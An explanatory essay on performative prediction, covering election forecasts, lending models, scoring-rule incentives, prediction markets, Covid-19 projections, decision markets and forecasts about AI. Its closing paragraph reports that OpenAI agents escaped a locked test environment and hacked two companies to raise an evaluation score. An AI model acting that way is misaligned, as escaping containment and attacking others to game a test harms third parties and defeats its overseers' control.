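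Smaller corrections would solve this. After the forecaster publishes 60%, the true probability is 35%. If she moves only 40% of the way towards 35%, she lowers her forecast by 10 points and reaches 50% in one step. Any fraction below 80% would get her to 50% eventually.

In practice, an election forecaster has to estimate the true probability after each forecast, and she has only one winner to check her estimate against. Polls during the campaign can show how voters are responding, but they may miss people who stay at home on the day. A price forecaster has an easier task, since each harvest produces an actual price to compare with her forecast.

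### When several forecasts would be correct

Both of those examples involve a self-defeating response. A self-fulfilling one can create several fixed points. Suppose a little-known candidate attracts donors and volunteers only if she looks able to win. Her chance is low when the forecast is low, rises quickly in the middle and levels off at the top, which gives an S-shaped curve such as

f(p) = 0.1 + 2.4p² − 1.6p³.

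This curve has fixed points at about 15%, 50% and 85%. If the forecaster publishes 15%, donors stay away and the candidate has a 15% chance. If the forecaster publishes 85%, donors arrive and she has an 85% chance. Publishing 50% would also be correct, but only if the number is exact. A forecaster who starts at 51% and repeatedly corrects the forecast will end up at 85%, and one who starts at 49% will end up at 15%.

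The forecaster's choice can therefore make the candidate a likely winner or a likely loser, and the forecast will be accurate either way, so a good record would not show special insight into politics. In Palacio-Vera's model, when everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public prediction even if no correct private prediction is possible, because her accuracy comes from people's trust in her.

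### Predictions about many people

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, extended these ideas to computer models that make predictions about many individuals, and called the subject performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it judges likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, it makes the same kind of repeated correction as the election forecaster.

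Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two kinds of good model. A model is stable if no alternative would have done better on the data that arose after the bank started using it. A model is optimal if it has the lowest possible error after people have responded to it. To see the difference, suppose a group of similar borrowers defaults at a rate of

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p,

where p is the bank's predicted default rate. The curve has one fixed point, 50%, and predicting it is stable.

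| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The correct prediction has the worst Brier score of any the bank could make. The two best scores come from predicting that nobody will default, which gives borrowers cheap loans, and from predicting that everyone will, which makes nearly all of them default. A bank that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the first.

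If the bank keeps retraining, it will drift towards 50%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the model's error curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction of training. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability and squared error, γ equals β and ε is the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign, so the condition is that this slope is below 1. The mild election response meets the condition with a slope of 0.6, but the strong one, with a slope of 1.5, does not. The loan example meets it with a slope of 0.9, so the bank is certain to end up with the least accurate prediction available.

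Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, however people respond. The forecaster makes a series of predictions, adjusting each one so that past errors cancel out, and then picks at random from the prediction rules used in the series. Random choice is needed when no single number would be right but a mixture of two would be right on average. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases. A bank with a million loans has enough cases for a small error, but someone forecasting presidential elections has too few.

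Perdomo also showed that calibrated predictions can have the largest possible squared error, as in the loan example. He concludes that forecasters should sometimes steer outcomes instead of only matching them. Hospitals already do this when they identify patients at high risk of readmission and give them extra care. Fybish and Susnjak point out that the prediction then turns out wrong because the care worked. Steering an election is dangerous, because a forecaster who published 0% or 100% to improve her score would be choosing the likely winner. An uninformative forecast of 50% would be better.

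### Why a forecaster might push the outcome

Forecasters who earn money or reputation from their scores may be tempted to influence the events they forecast. When a forecast has no effect on events, an honest forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. That is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. A forecaster who can make an event more certain can therefore expect a better score without learning anything new about it.

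*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that, in two simple models of how people respond to a forecast, proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. In one model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the published forecast.

| How far the probability moves towards the forecast | Best forecast to publish | Probability afterwards | Expected score | Score for publishing 70% |
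|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| A quarter of the way | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Half the way | 100% | 85% | 0.150 | 0.210 |

In every row, 70% is a fixed point, so a correct public forecast is possible. The most influential forecaster still does better by announcing that the event is certain, which is false but raises its probability to 85%.

In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, for example because a favourite's supporters stay at home. The forecaster then scores best by publishing a less confident forecast. For an event that starts at 70%, the fixed point is about 67.5%, but publishing about 65% gives the best expected score. A reader who suspects manipulation therefore can't tell which way to adjust the forecast without knowing how people respond to it.

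Chan considers fining forecasters who misreport. Larger fines bring the forecast that pays the forecaster most closer to the honest one, but the two never match while pay also depends on the score. Paying a flat fee and still fining misreports would solve the problem in theory. An auditor would still have to find out what the forecaster believed, perhaps from internal documents, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

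### How voters respond to a win probability

Whether this matters in elections depends on how steep f is. A standard model from political science has people vote if

PB + D > C,

where P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is the benefit to them if their side wins, D is their sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A lopsided forecast lowers the P that people perceive. In a large election the real P is close to zero, so the forecast can matter only if people overestimate their influence or vote on a rough sense of whether the race is close.

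*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) used a game to test how forecasts affect the decision to vote. The researchers recruited 1,171 people online, gave each $15 and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share between 40% and 60% and a separate probability of victory, both set at random.

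Players voted less as the probability moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points from even. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect per point was nearly as large (0.13 against 0.17), but the estimate was much less certain, and a vote share can move only a few points before a race becomes hopeless. Players who did well on a test of probability responded much like those who did badly, so the effect doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand percentages.

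Many people misunderstand election forecasts given as probabilities. In one experiment, Westwood and colleagues described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. People who read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. Those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, which the researchers treated as equivalent, expected her to get 64.6% on average. Among people who saw only the probability, 8.6% gave almost the same number as their estimate of her vote share.

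The two descriptions were not quite equivalent. Half of the people who saw only a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, and a candidate on 55% with a margin that small would be almost certain to win. But showing the margin did not change people's answers, so this difference between the descriptions is unlikely to explain the result.

About 93% of people in the survey said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Saying so takes no effort, so the researchers put more weight on the game. The game leaves out other influences on real turnout, such as civic duty, pressure from friends and campaigns that drive people to the polls. Evidence from real elections also suggests that people vote less when the result seems clear, but its strength varies. Westwood and colleagues cite a study in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after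 exit polls came out. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. Telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout in one field experiment, but telling them by postcard had no detectable effect.

Lower turnout doesn't by itself change who wins. Players in the game responded about equally whether their team was ahead or behind, so a forecast that both sides saw would reduce both sides' votes. Westwood and colleagues argue that the 2016 forecasts could have hurt Hillary Clinton because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences.

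A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a candidate's expected vote share is 52%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives her an 84% chance of winning. Suppose also that half of her supporters and a quarter of her opponent's see that forecast and respond as strongly as the players in the game. About 5.8% of those who see it then stay at home, which lowers her expected vote share to 51.6% and her chance of winning to 79%. The fixed point is about 80%.

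On these assumptions f is nearly flat, and an election forecaster can publish a correct forecast by lowering her private one by about 4 points, which is less than the error in most forecasts. But the response to the forecast also shrinks the expected margin of victory by 0.7 points, which could decide a very close state. Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points, Wisconsin by 0.8 and Michigan by 0.2.

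### Prediction markets

Traders respond to forecasts as well. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the prediction market PredictIt rose above 50% and US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Because the forecast was an error, the episode is close to an experiment, although traders could have misread the same early counts themselves.

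PredictIt is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents serves as a published probability of about 60%. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that these prices can change events by giving donors, journalists and party leaders a shared view of who can win. He expects the greatest effect when a price change lasts, many traders contribute to it and rival markets agree. For trading after a piece of news, he builds an index that combines whether the price keeps moving in the same direction, how one-sided the trading is and how widely it is spread among traders. He applies the index to Donald Trump's price on the market Polymarket in 2024.

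| Event | Immediate change in price | Change after four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

The index values are rough, because Nechepurenko had no figures for how widely trading was spread and assumed a moderate level for all three events. The index also counts one-sided trading as a sign of agreement, though someone trying to move the price could equally produce it. Above all, he did not measure what donors or politicians did. The debate has the lowest index, yet Biden left the race within a month. Party leaders may have been reacting to the debate itself, to polls or to the separate market on whether Biden would withdraw, where the probability rose from about 19% to 50% within a day or so. Nechepurenko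 accepts that the size of any effect on behaviour is still unknown.

His stronger finding is that the most prominent market need not be the most accurate. He cites a study of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. By the study's measure, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of those on Polymarket, the most widely cited of the three platforms. The platforms differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why PredictIt did better.

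According to Nechepurenko, Polymarket had its greatest influence between June and August, when small orders could still move its prices a long way. A trader who holds 10 million contracts on a candidate gains $100,000 in expected value for every percentage point added to the candidate's real chance of winning. A cheap purchase that raises the candidate's price and persuades donors that she is viable could therefore pay for itself, but the trader will lose money if it makes her supporters complacent instead.

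## Covid-19 projections and the case for conditional forecasts

A forecast can change the outcome of an epidemic far more than that of an election, because a government that believes the forecast may close schools and tell people to stay at home. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. A week later the British government told people to stay at home.

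### The projections in Report 9

The team used a computer model that simulated people who lived in households, went to school or work and met others in the community. About a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others (the R0) and that 0.9% of infected people would die. On those assumptions, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and demand for intensive care would peak at more than 30 times the number of beds. For Britain's population of about 65 million, multiplying 81% × 0.9% × 65 million gives about 470,000 deaths, which is close to the model's figure.

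Ferguson and colleagues called this course of events "unlikely", because it assumed that the government would impose no controls and people would not change their behaviour. They compared this projection with two kinds of policy. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others. It would halve the deaths, but about 250,000 people in Britain would still die and demand for beds would be at least eight times capacity. Suppression would shrink the epidemic by pushing the number of people each case infects below 1. The team recommended suppression, and said it had reached that view only in the previous few days, when it doubled its estimate of the need for intensive care based on data from Italy and Britain.

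Suppression had to last until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more. Ferguson and colleagues tested a trigger for turning some measures on and off, which would give people some relief. Social distancing and school closures would start when weekly new Covid-19 cases in intensive care passed a set number, and stop when they fell to a quarter of it. Isolation and household quarantine would continue throughout. The table gives the results for Britain with an R0 of 2.4. At the time, Britain could expand intensive care to about 5,000 beds.

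| Weekly intensive-care cases that start restrictions | Deaths over two years | Peak beds needed | Share of time under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 | None |

Lowering the trigger from 400 cases to 60 prevents more than three-quarters of the deaths and adds only seven percentage points to the share of time under restrictions. Acting early helps so much because restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital admissions. If admissions double every five days, they grow sevenfold in two weeks and 18-fold in three.

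Officials can also use the trigger without knowing R0. With a trigger of 100 cases, deaths range from 8,300 if R0 is 2.0 to 16,000 if it is 2.6. The rule protects hospitals, because peak demand for beds stays below 2,000 across that range. But restrictions are in force 61% to 84% of the time, and schools and businesses would find it hard to plan because nobody could know far in advance when restrictions would start or stop.

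### Testing a projection whose condition never held

Far fewer than 510,000 people in Britain died of Covid-19 over the next two years. That does not refute the projection, because people changed their behaviour and the government imposed controls. Deaths were well above the 8,700 to 39,000 in the table, but that does not refute those figures either, because Britain never adopted the trigger rule.

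Researchers could still test the projection by checking its assumptions as better data arrived. The team gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the share of infected people who would die. If deaths scale in proportion, the projected death toll with no action could be from about 230,000 to 790,000. Varying R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 moves it only from 410,000 to 550,000. Blood tests that show how many people have had the virus would therefore have been especially valuable, because they help establish how deadly it is.

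Hospital admissions in the second half of March 2020 provided a second test of the model. Most of those patients had caught the virus before the restrictions began, so a model that was badly wrong about early growth would have predicted admissions poorly. Earlier data could not test the model because the team had adjusted it to match deaths up to 14 March.

The best test would be to put the restrictions and behaviour that actually occurred into the original model, leave the rest of it unchanged, and compare its results with the deaths that followed. If other parts could be changed, the tester could adjust the model until it fitted. Even a good result would support the projection of 510,000 deaths only indirectly, because that projection assumed no restrictions and the test would use a period that had them.

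*CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the report's tables. CODECHECK, a scheme for independently rerunning scientific code, certified these files. The certificate is evidence that the code produces the published numbers, but not that the virus behaves as the code assumes.

### When no single probability is correct

Ferguson and colleagues avoided a problem that a plain forecast would have had. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without restrictions and impossible with them, and officials impose restrictions whenever its published probability is above 50%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this case to show that a correct forecast may not exist. If the forecaster publishes a probability above 50%, officials act and the true probability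 is 0%, but if she publishes 50% or less, they do nothing and it is 100%. There is no fixed point, where the published and true probabilities match, because the officials' response jumps at the threshold.

The problem doesn't depend on restrictions working perfectly. Suppose they cut the chance of a large outbreak from 90% to 20%.

| Officials act if the forecast is above | Correct single forecast |
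|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, and they act |
| 50% | None |
| 95% | 90%, and they do not act |

No single probability is a correct forecast if the threshold is at least 20% but below 90%. These are exactly the thresholds at which the officials would make a different choice after reading 20% than after reading 90%.

The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 90% chance of an outbreak without restrictions and a 20% chance with them. Whichever option officials choose after reading both, her forecast for that option still holds. Officials can also see that restrictions would lower the risk by 70 percentage points, the figure they need for the cost-loss rule.

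Boeken and colleagues worked out when this remedy is reliable. The pair stays correct if, once we know what officials did, the forecast tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outbreak | action, forecast) = P(outbreak | action).

This holds if the forecast can affect the outbreak only by changing the action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outbreak. They also proved a converse. If we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If any route stays open, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but it is always possible to construct a case like the one above, in which every forecast is wrong.

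Forecasters can also keep to short horizons. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland whose forecasters looked only a short way ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect. Such forecasts are useful for deciding how many nurses to call in next week, but not for deciding whether to close schools.

### Paying for honest conditional forecasts

Even when a correct pair of forecasts exists, a forecaster may score better by publishing a false one. Suppose officials can try to end an outbreak with mass testing, which has a 50% chance of success, or a travel ban, which has a 25% chance. They will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, officials choose testing and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead reports 20% for testing and 25% for the ban, officials choose the ban and her expected score improves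 to 0.19.

Her forecast for the ban is correct, and her false forecast for testing is never checked against evidence. She has improved her score by halving the chance of ending the outbreak. Chan found a similar incentive for single forecasts, but here it remains even though the conditions have removed the forecast's direct influence. Boeken and colleagues proved that, in general, ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee honesty unless we restrict how officials respond to forecasts.

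One of their solutions is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. For example, she might earn 1 point if the outbreak ends, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score).

- If she is honest, officials choose testing, and she expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65.
- If she steers them to the ban, she expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41.

The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected results between the options, which is 0.25 here. If it were much larger, she could again earn more by steering officials towards whichever outcome was easier to predict. Officials therefore need some idea of how far apart the options are before they ask her, and they need to agree on how to measure success. For a lockdown, they would have to weigh deaths against lost schooling.

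Their other solution removes the reward for choosing an easy subject. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if she made no error. She reduced the second part by steering officials to the ban. If officials subtract an estimate of that uncertainty, she gains nothing by steering them. But to make the estimate, they need at least two comparable cases for each action they take. A health service that forecasts results for hundreds of hospitals has enough cases, but a government deciding on one national lockdown does not.

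Neither method checks the forecast for the option that officials reject. A forecaster who reports 50% for testing can report 5% or 45% for the ban without affecting her pay, because officials choose testing either way. Anyone who later quotes the difference between the two figures as the benefit of testing is relying on a forecast for the ban that she had no financial reason to get right.

### Hidden information and other responses

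Officials often know things that forecasters don't, and their decisions can reveal what they know. Suppose severe and mild waves of infection are equally likely, and only officials have the hospital data that show which one is coming.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that officials impose restrictions | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of overwhelmed hospitals with restrictions | 40% | 10% |
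| Chance of overwhelmed hospitals without restrictions | 80% | 20% |

Suppose restrictions halve the chance that hospitals are overwhelmed, from 80% to 40% in a severe wave and from 20% to 10% in a mild one. Suppose also that 90% of waves are severe when officials impose restrictions, and 10% are severe when they don't. The chance of overwhelmed hospitals is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%, with restrictions, and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%, without them. A forecaster who publishes these figures is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who reads them as cause and effect will wrongly conclude that restrictions make hospitals more likely to be overwhelmed.

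The blogger Dynomight makes this objection to conditional prediction markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, and complains about people who expect such markets "to conjure causal relationships from thin air". Boeken and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that nothing influences both the action and the outcome. In practice, officials could publish the hospital data before asking for forecasts. The forecaster could then report 40% and 80% for a severe wave, which gives the right comparison. Officials could instead promise to follow the forecasts and ignore their private data, but that would discard their best evidence.

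A forecast that is conditional on government policy can still change the outcome through the public's own response. People who read that an outbreak is likely may stay at home whatever the government does, and Ferguson and colleagues thought large changes of this kind highly likely. Suppose the chance of an outbreak without restrictions is 90% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 90% for the no-restrictions case, the chance falls to 45% and the forecast is wrong. The conditional forecast is therefore performative, but a gradual response leaves a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is published, which here is 60%.

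She could prevent this feedback by adding behaviour to the condition, for example "if there are no restrictions and people go out as much as they did in January". But each addition makes the condition less likely to hold, so the forecast becomes harder to check and less relevant to the choice officials face. The no-action projection in Report 9 is an extreme case. Its condition excluded every response, so publishing the projection could not change the projected outcome, but nobody would ever observe that outcome. A minister choosing between a lockdown and milder advice would have learned more from a projection in which frightened people stayed at home without orders.

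A forecast that is conditional on a policy can also affect the outcome it predicts. Report 9 assumed 70% compliance with isolation and 50% with quarantine. If an alarming forecast persuades more people to comply, the expected outcome under the same policy changes, unless the forecast is also conditional on the level of compliance.

### Decision markets and the need for a lottery

Economists have tried to collect conditional forecasts through trading. In *My Best Idea*, Robin Hanson says he began thinking in about 1988 about using speculative markets on many more topics. He combined this idea with an older principle, that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule that uses their prices to choose an action.

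The obvious rule, taking the action with the best forecast, has the same flaw as the choice between testing and the travel ban. As Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, only the chosen action produces a result to score. Trades on the other actions are void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* concludes that manipulation can therefore be free. A trader who wants the travel ban can push down testing's price in the market, and if officials then choose the ban, those trades have no financial effect.

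The standard repair is to choose partly by lottery. Every action keeps some chance of selection, and when officials carry out an action, they multiply the forecaster's score for it by one over the chance it had. An action with a 1% chance counts 100 times as much when it comes up. On average the two effects cancel:

chance of the action × (score ÷ chance of the action) = score.

The forecaster's expected total is then the same as if officials tried every action and scored them all. In the earlier example, honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Reporting 20% for testing raises the testing part from 0.25 to 0.34 and the total to 0.53, which is worse. Steering officials towards the ban no longer helps the forecaster, because the total doesn't depend on which action officials favour.

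With a lottery, officials must sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. Suppose a government in March 2020 had used a lottery to choose between no measures and all four measures with a trigger of 100 cases. Report 9 projected 497,000 more deaths with no measures, assuming an R0 of 2.4.

| Chance of choosing no measures | Expected extra deaths | Multiplier on the score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
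| 10% | 49,700 | 10 |
| 1% | 4,970 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 497 | 1,000 |

No government could defend any of these rows to the public. Making the chance smaller saves lives but makes the payments vary more, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. The promise to follow the lottery is also hard to believe, because ministers would be under enormous pressure to ignore a result of "no measures". Traders who expected them to ignore it would treat the chance as zero and could again misstate the forecast for that option without risk.

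Lotteries make sense for small, reversible choices, such as which of two vaccination letters to send. A health service can send each letter to a random half of patients and see which brings more people in. Closing schools in randomly chosen regions would be harder to justify, and infections would spread between regions and blur the comparison.

For large decisions, officials could ask for advice instead of probabilities. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* that a decision-maker can induce a single expert to recommend the action the decision-maker would most prefer, for a broad class of preferences. This needs no lottery, but a minister who receives only a recommendation can't see how close the decision was, or whether it would change if lost schooling counted for more.

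### How a scenario hub graded its projections

The United States has the most evidence on how conditional projections of Covid-19 performed. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues assessed the 14 rounds that the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022 in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). In almost every round, the Hub chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread, and set a high and a low value for each, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams made projections for all four.

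A projection can be bad because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about a scenario that did. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two. They first checked whether the scenarios' high and low assumptions had bracketed what happened. If two scenarios assumed that 70% and 80% of people would be vaccinated, for example, an actual figure of 76% counted as a success. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 uncertainties, and the scenarios had bracketed 14 of those 19. They lacked the data to check the assumptions about restrictions, the condition that mattered most in Report 9.

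Howerton and colleagues then selected the weeks in which a scenario was close enough to events to test the models fairly. They dropped the rest of a round once a variant that its scenarios had not anticipated made up half of national infections. This happened in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection, and removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they graded the one or two scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variants, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. The Hub also took about five weeks to turn scenarios into published projections, and it cancelled one round because Omicron appeared before the round's release.

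| Test | Result for the Hub's combined projection |
|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% range | 78% to 80% |
| The same test for a typical single model | 40% to 42% |
| Error compared with assuming no change from current levels | 39% to 58% lower |
| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 41% to 104% higher |
| Weeks in which it correctly projected a rise, fall or level trend | 43%, against 33% by chance |
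| Actual rises that it identified | 24% |

Combining the models helped a lot, but the combined projection was still overconfident. About 21% of outcomes fell outside a range that should have contained 95% of them. The comparison with four-week forecasts is harsh on the projections, because those forecasters had much newer data for most of the period. The failure to identify rises is more serious for planners, because hospitals need extra staff before admissions rise.

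Better scenarios didn't reliably produce better projections. For the Delta variant in 2021, the Hub's assumptions about how easily the virus spread bracketed the true value, but its projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people relaxed their precautions while cases were low in early summer. The Hub did much better on the first Omicron wave, when it had early data from South Africa and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

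If the models were sound and the grading had picked the right scenarios, the selected scenarios should have produced the best projections. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario further from events, or one that an unexpected variant had overtaken, scored at least as well, presumably because errors in the model and in the assumptions cancelled out. Choosing the closest scenario afterwards also favours the Hub over ordinary forecasters, who had only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that occurred might be a better test. A similar test would have suited Report 9.

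Neither method tests the comparison officials use to choose a policy. The Hub's projections informed the 2022 American decision to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages, and the case for boosters rested on the difference between scenarios with and without them. Suppose a model projects 50,000 hospital admissions with boosters and 80,000 without (both numbers are invented). Officials recommend boosters, 50,000 people are admitted, and the model gets a perfect score. If the true figure without boosters would have been 55,000, the model has overstated their benefit sixfold. Officials couldn't detect that error from admissions after the decision, but they could detect it with a trial that compares people who did and did not get the booster.

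## How forecasts about AI act on AI development

Epidemic projections change behaviour mainly through ministers and worried households, but forecasts about AI also reach the people who build the technology. Companies and investors may treat a forecast date as a target, and people who fear the predicted outcome may try to slow development. AI systems also learn from text that includes the forecasts. The evidence for these three effects differs greatly in kind and strength.

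### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. People call the trend Moore's law, although no law of nature requires it.

By the 1990s, chipmakers were using Moore's law as a plan. Their American trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, made it the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Sarma and colleagues say this let firms, investors and governments coordinate research and spending years ahead. Moore said in 1996 that a trend of this kind "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knows it will fall behind its competitors if it doesn't keep up with the trend.

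A shared schedule helps because no chipmaker can launch a new generation of chips alone. Each generation needs new machines, materials and design software, which come from different firms and have to be ready together. Suppose the industry could launch a generation every two years or every three. If everyone expects two, suppliers aim for two and the chipmaker can meet that date. If everyone expects three, a supplier that finishes early has no customers for a year. Both schedules are fixed points, meaning that each comes true if everyone expects it, and the industry can settle on the faster one if everyone believes a roadmap that calls for it.

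The roadmap can influence which schedule the industry follows, but only among those that physics allows. For decades, shrinking a transistor made it both cheaper and faster, a combination few technologies offer. In the mid-2000s, higher clock speeds began to produce more heat than chips could shed, so speeds levelled off even though the roadmaps had projected further increases. Demand mattered too, because each generation's sales had to pay for the next generation's factories. The trend was nearly 30 years old when the association published its 1994 roadmap, so the roadmap can't have started it, though the informal expectation Moore described may have helped earlier.

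Moore's remark is good evidence that firms used the curve as a target, since he ran one of them. It provides little evidence of how much slower progress would have been without a shared target. Measuring that would require comparing the chip industry with one that had the same physics and customers but no roadmap. The most defensible reading is that the roadmap coordinated firms and perhaps sped up their schedule, while physics and demand made sustained improvement possible.

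### Whether AI forecasts attract money and rivals

Sarma and colleagues expect something similar for AI. They say optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment, but they name no particular investment or hire as an example. A documented case would be a board paper or funding decision in which someone says they spent more because of a forecast.

Statements by company leaders don't settle whether forecasts affect AI development. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. These leaders also control their companies' budgets, so their forecasts are partly statements of what the companies intend to do, and may help them raise money. A new model that performs well also gives people a reason both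 to forecast faster progress and to invest, so forecasts and investment can rise together without either causing the other.

A better test would use a forecast that changed for reasons unrelated to the technology. In 2018, FiveThirtyEight's election forecast shifted because of an error in handling early vote counts, and bond yields moved. The AI Futures Project's revision of December 2025 comes fairly close to such a test, because much of the shift to later dates came from a new modelling assumption. If investors had cited the later dates when they cut spending, that would be strong evidence that such forecasts affect investment.

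AI forecasts also give companies less to coordinate around than a chip roadmap does. A supplier can't work out from a forecast date for AGI what to deliver or when. Trends in computing power or in METR's time horizon are closer to Moore's law, because a company can check each year whether it has kept up.

If forecasts do attract money, forecasters risk counting their own influence as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI's course, because it shows that the industry believes in near-term progress. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, and investors respond by spending more. She takes the spending as a sign of their confidence and raises her forecast to 50%. She should allow for the extra computing power, which may well bring AGI closer, but she shouldn't treat the investors' confidence as independent evidence, because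 it came from her forecast.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

The record is better for forecasts that lead people to ask for a slowdown. On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Twelve days later, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for some of its new abilities.

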